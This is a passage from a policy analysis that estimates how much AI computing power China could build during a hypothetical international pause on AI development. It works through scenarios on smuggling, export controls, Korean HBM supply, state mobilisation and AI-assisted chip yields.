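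| Scenario | Share of Nvidia's 2026 output after two, three and five years | Number of late-2026 clusters after two, three and five years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4%, 10%, 33% | 0.3, 0.8, 2.6 |
| Middle | 9%, 22%, 110% | 0.7, 1.7, 8.6 |
| High | 17%, 52%, 247% | 1.3, 4.0, 19 |

In the middle scenario, China would need between two and three years of domestic production to fill one of these clusters. If its existing chips could serve all its customers, every new chip could go to training and the three-year number would double to 3.5. If poor software held Ascends to 15% of their peak speed, every number in the last column would halve.

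A site can also run many jobs at once. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that developers don't necessarily use a whole data centre for one training run. The number of clusters is therefore a better measure of China's total research computing than of how many frontier models it could train.

Five American developers together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. This is more than China would make in three years in the middle scenario. OpenAI used 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million.

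The comparison would get worse for China if other countries stopped training but kept building data centres. The largest site has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI expects a site with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. China's three-year total in the middle scenario would provide less than half that site's training capacity.

### If chip factories elsewhere keep running, or stop

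A pause on AI development would not have to stop chip production. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let factories keep making AI chips under monitoring, because the chips have other valuable uses. If monitoring proved impossible, it would ban new AI chips altogether. The draft notes that China has a domestic supply chain for AI chips. Inspectors would have no access to that supply chain if China stayed outside the agreement.

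If foreign factories kept running, smugglers could continue to bring finished accelerators into China. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 190,000 to 1.3 million. Three years at that rate would add 1.4 million to China's own output. That is more than a quarter of the middle scenario's three-year total. The smuggled Nvidia chips would also be easier to train on than Chinese ones.

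If the factories stopped, China would eventually lose this supply and the smuggled memory. That memory accounts for only 100,000 H100-equivalents a year in the high scenario, and the low and middle scenarios would not change because they include no foreign parts. But a broad halt might also leave many foreign accelerators idle. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch figure of about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone is adding 23 million in 2026. If smugglers moved 1% of that combined stock to China, they would bring in about 430,000 H100-equivalents, or 60% of China's 2027 output in the middle scenario.

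The draft treaty treats factories as a bigger concern than chips, because AI chips last only a few years and a factory can keep producing new ones. In the middle scenario, China would end a five-year pause with 25 million H100-equivalents and the capacity to make at least 12 million more every year.

### If export controls lapse, or tighten

Loosening controls on HBM would increase output fastest, because Chinese companies could put foreign memory into accelerators within months. Samsung's last-minute shipments in December 2024 totaled 7 million stacks. That many 24 GB stacks would supply 1.4 million 950DTs, or about 700,000 H100-equivalents. One month of open trade could therefore double the middle scenario's output for 2027.

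Longer access to foreign HBM would add more chips. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to account for 12% of the world's HBM wafers at the end of 2028. Foreign makers would then be starting about 720,000 HBM wafers a month. If China bought a tenth of their output, and they had a 70% yield against China's 40%, its supply of working HBM would more than double. Its AI chip output in 2028 could rise from 1.4 million H100-equivalents to about 3 million, and SMIC would have enough processor wafers for them.

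Changing the export controls on chipmaking tools would affect how many wafers China can make, but only after a long delay. SMIC's suppliers need more than 24 months to deliver some equipment, and wafers made with it take another eight months to become accelerators. If the US and its allies dropped the controls in January 2027, most of the additional accelerators would arrive after mid-2029, too late for much of a three-year pause.

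The controls matter more in a five-year pause. *Innovation under Pressure* estimates that SMIC has enough of ASML's DUV machines for about 70,000 advanced wafers a month. The middle scenario needs 60,000 for AI chips alone by 2031. If China could not make more than 70,000 in total and kept 20,000 for phones and other chips, its AI chip output in 2031 would be 10.4 million H100-equivalents instead of 12.5 million. The high scenario needs 100,000 for AI chips, so it depends on more ASML machines, Chinese immersion machines that work well, or both.

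An effective ban on spare parts and servicing could reduce the capacity China already has. If the ban made SMIC lose 15% of its advanced wafers each year from 2028, AI chips in the low scenario would get about 10,000 wafers a month in 2031 instead of 20,000, and output would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.9 million.

Two Chinese memory makers have kept expanding despite such bans. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, the flash-memory maker YMTC has worked without American tools or servicing since 2022, and CXMT has been unable to buy American tools since January 2025. The article forecasts that by 2028 new Chinese factories will be able to run with half their tools made in China. Lithography is the exception, so losing ASML's engineers would probably hurt more than losing American ones.

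### If falling demand frees Korean memory

Memory makers are less likely to risk breaking export controls when they can sell everything legally. Wang and colleagues expect the shortage of ordinary memory to worsen in 2027 and think it could last through 2028. A pause could reduce legal demand by cutting orders from Nvidia, which Epoch AI expects to use 44% of the world's HBM in 2027 and 2028.

Demand might fall less than it first appears if a pause stopped only research and training, because developers would still need chips to serve their customers. OpenAI's even split between these uses suggests about half of a frontier developer's demand would remain. Korean makers could also convert some HBM lines to ordinary memory, which they could still sell if the shortage lasted. A halt to all AI chip production would put much more pressure on them, especially if their governments didn't pay for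 the idle lines.

Samsung turned to Chinese customers in 2024 because it had too few Western ones. Selling them HBM directly would be illegal under today's rules, but Wang and colleagues describe foreign offices and partner companies that re-export it, and firms that ship it inside partly assembled modules, from which Chinese companies can recover the memory.

Each 1% of foreign HBM that reached China this way in 2028 would add about 11% to its supply, or 160,000 H100-equivalents. A small leak would therefore matter much more to China than to Samsung or SK Hynix.

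Cheaper memory would also reduce CXMT's profits from ordinary memory, leaving it less money for expansion but making HBM more attractive by comparison. CXMT would probably make fewer wafers in total but use a larger share of them for HBM, and it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

### If the Chinese government mobilises the industry

The government's quickest option is to make CXMT use more of its wafers for HBM. Wang and colleagues forecast that HBM will take 20% of CXMT's wafers at the end of 2028, which already assumes some government pressure. Raising that share to 40% would double the middle scenario's 2029 output to 6 million H100-equivalents, and the scenario has enough processor wafers for that many.

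Cost is unlikely to stop CXMT from making more HBM. If it switched another 100,000 wafers a month to HBM, it would give up about $16 billion a year in sales of ordinary memory, at its expected revenue of about $13,500 per wafer, but it would earn part of that back from the HBM. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, the current phase of China's main chip fund has $47 billion, and a newer technology fund could eventually mobilise up to $144 billion. Equipment is the harder problem, because CXMT can't import some of the tools that fill the vertical holes in HBM dies.

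Government agencies also disagree about how to spend the money. *Innovation under Pressure* describes a rivalry between officials who want Huawei to lead the industry and a ministry that thinks Huawei already has too much influence. The main fund has paid out slowly after corruption scandals. A pause elsewhere might make these agencies cooperate, but it might also make the problem seem less urgent.

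China could also make more AI processors by moving SMIC's wafers from phone chips to AI chips. The government already helps decide which designers get those wafers, Nikkei Asia reported. Moving them would add nothing while memory is the limit. In the low scenario, it could raise 2030 output from 2.4 million H100-equivalents to 3 million, the most that memory allows that year. The effect would be greater in 2031, when there would be enough memory for 7.8 million but enough processors for only 2.9 million.

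Mobilisation could also concentrate China's chips in one project. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the computing power in a single project matters more than a country's total, and notes that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced computing power in 2025. In the group's scenario, China gathers about two thirds of its computing power in one national project. Two thirds of the middle scenario's three-year total would be 3.4 million H100-equivalents, twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. This would require no additional chips, but it would leave China's other developers with far fewer.

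### If AI helps Chinese chip engineers

AI could help engineers find the causes of defects, plan experiments and design chips that tolerate faults, all of which would raise yields. How much it would help is uncertain, but the assumed yields leave limited room for improvement. If AI helped CXMT reach an HBM yield of 50% in 2028 instead of 40%, and SK Hynix's level of about 70% in 2029 instead of 50%, the middle scenario's three-year total would rise by 31%, from 5.1 million H100-equivalents to 6.7 million.

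Better processor yields would increase output only in years when processors limit it. In the middle scenario for 2031, raising the die yield from 50% to 60% would increase output from 12.5 million to 15 million, close to the most that the memory supply would allow.

AI can't remove most of the delays in manufacturing. SMIC's engineers could still try only about six successive changes in a three-year pause, though AI could help them choose better ones. Equipment that takes two years to arrive would also delay expansion, however well the engineers planned the new line.

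Software can be improved without these delays. If AI helped Huawei's programmers raise the training speed of Ascend chips from 30% to 40% of their peak, every chip would do a third more work, including those already in data centres. The middle scenario's three-year total would then be equivalent to 2.3 of the late-2026 clusters instead of 1.7.
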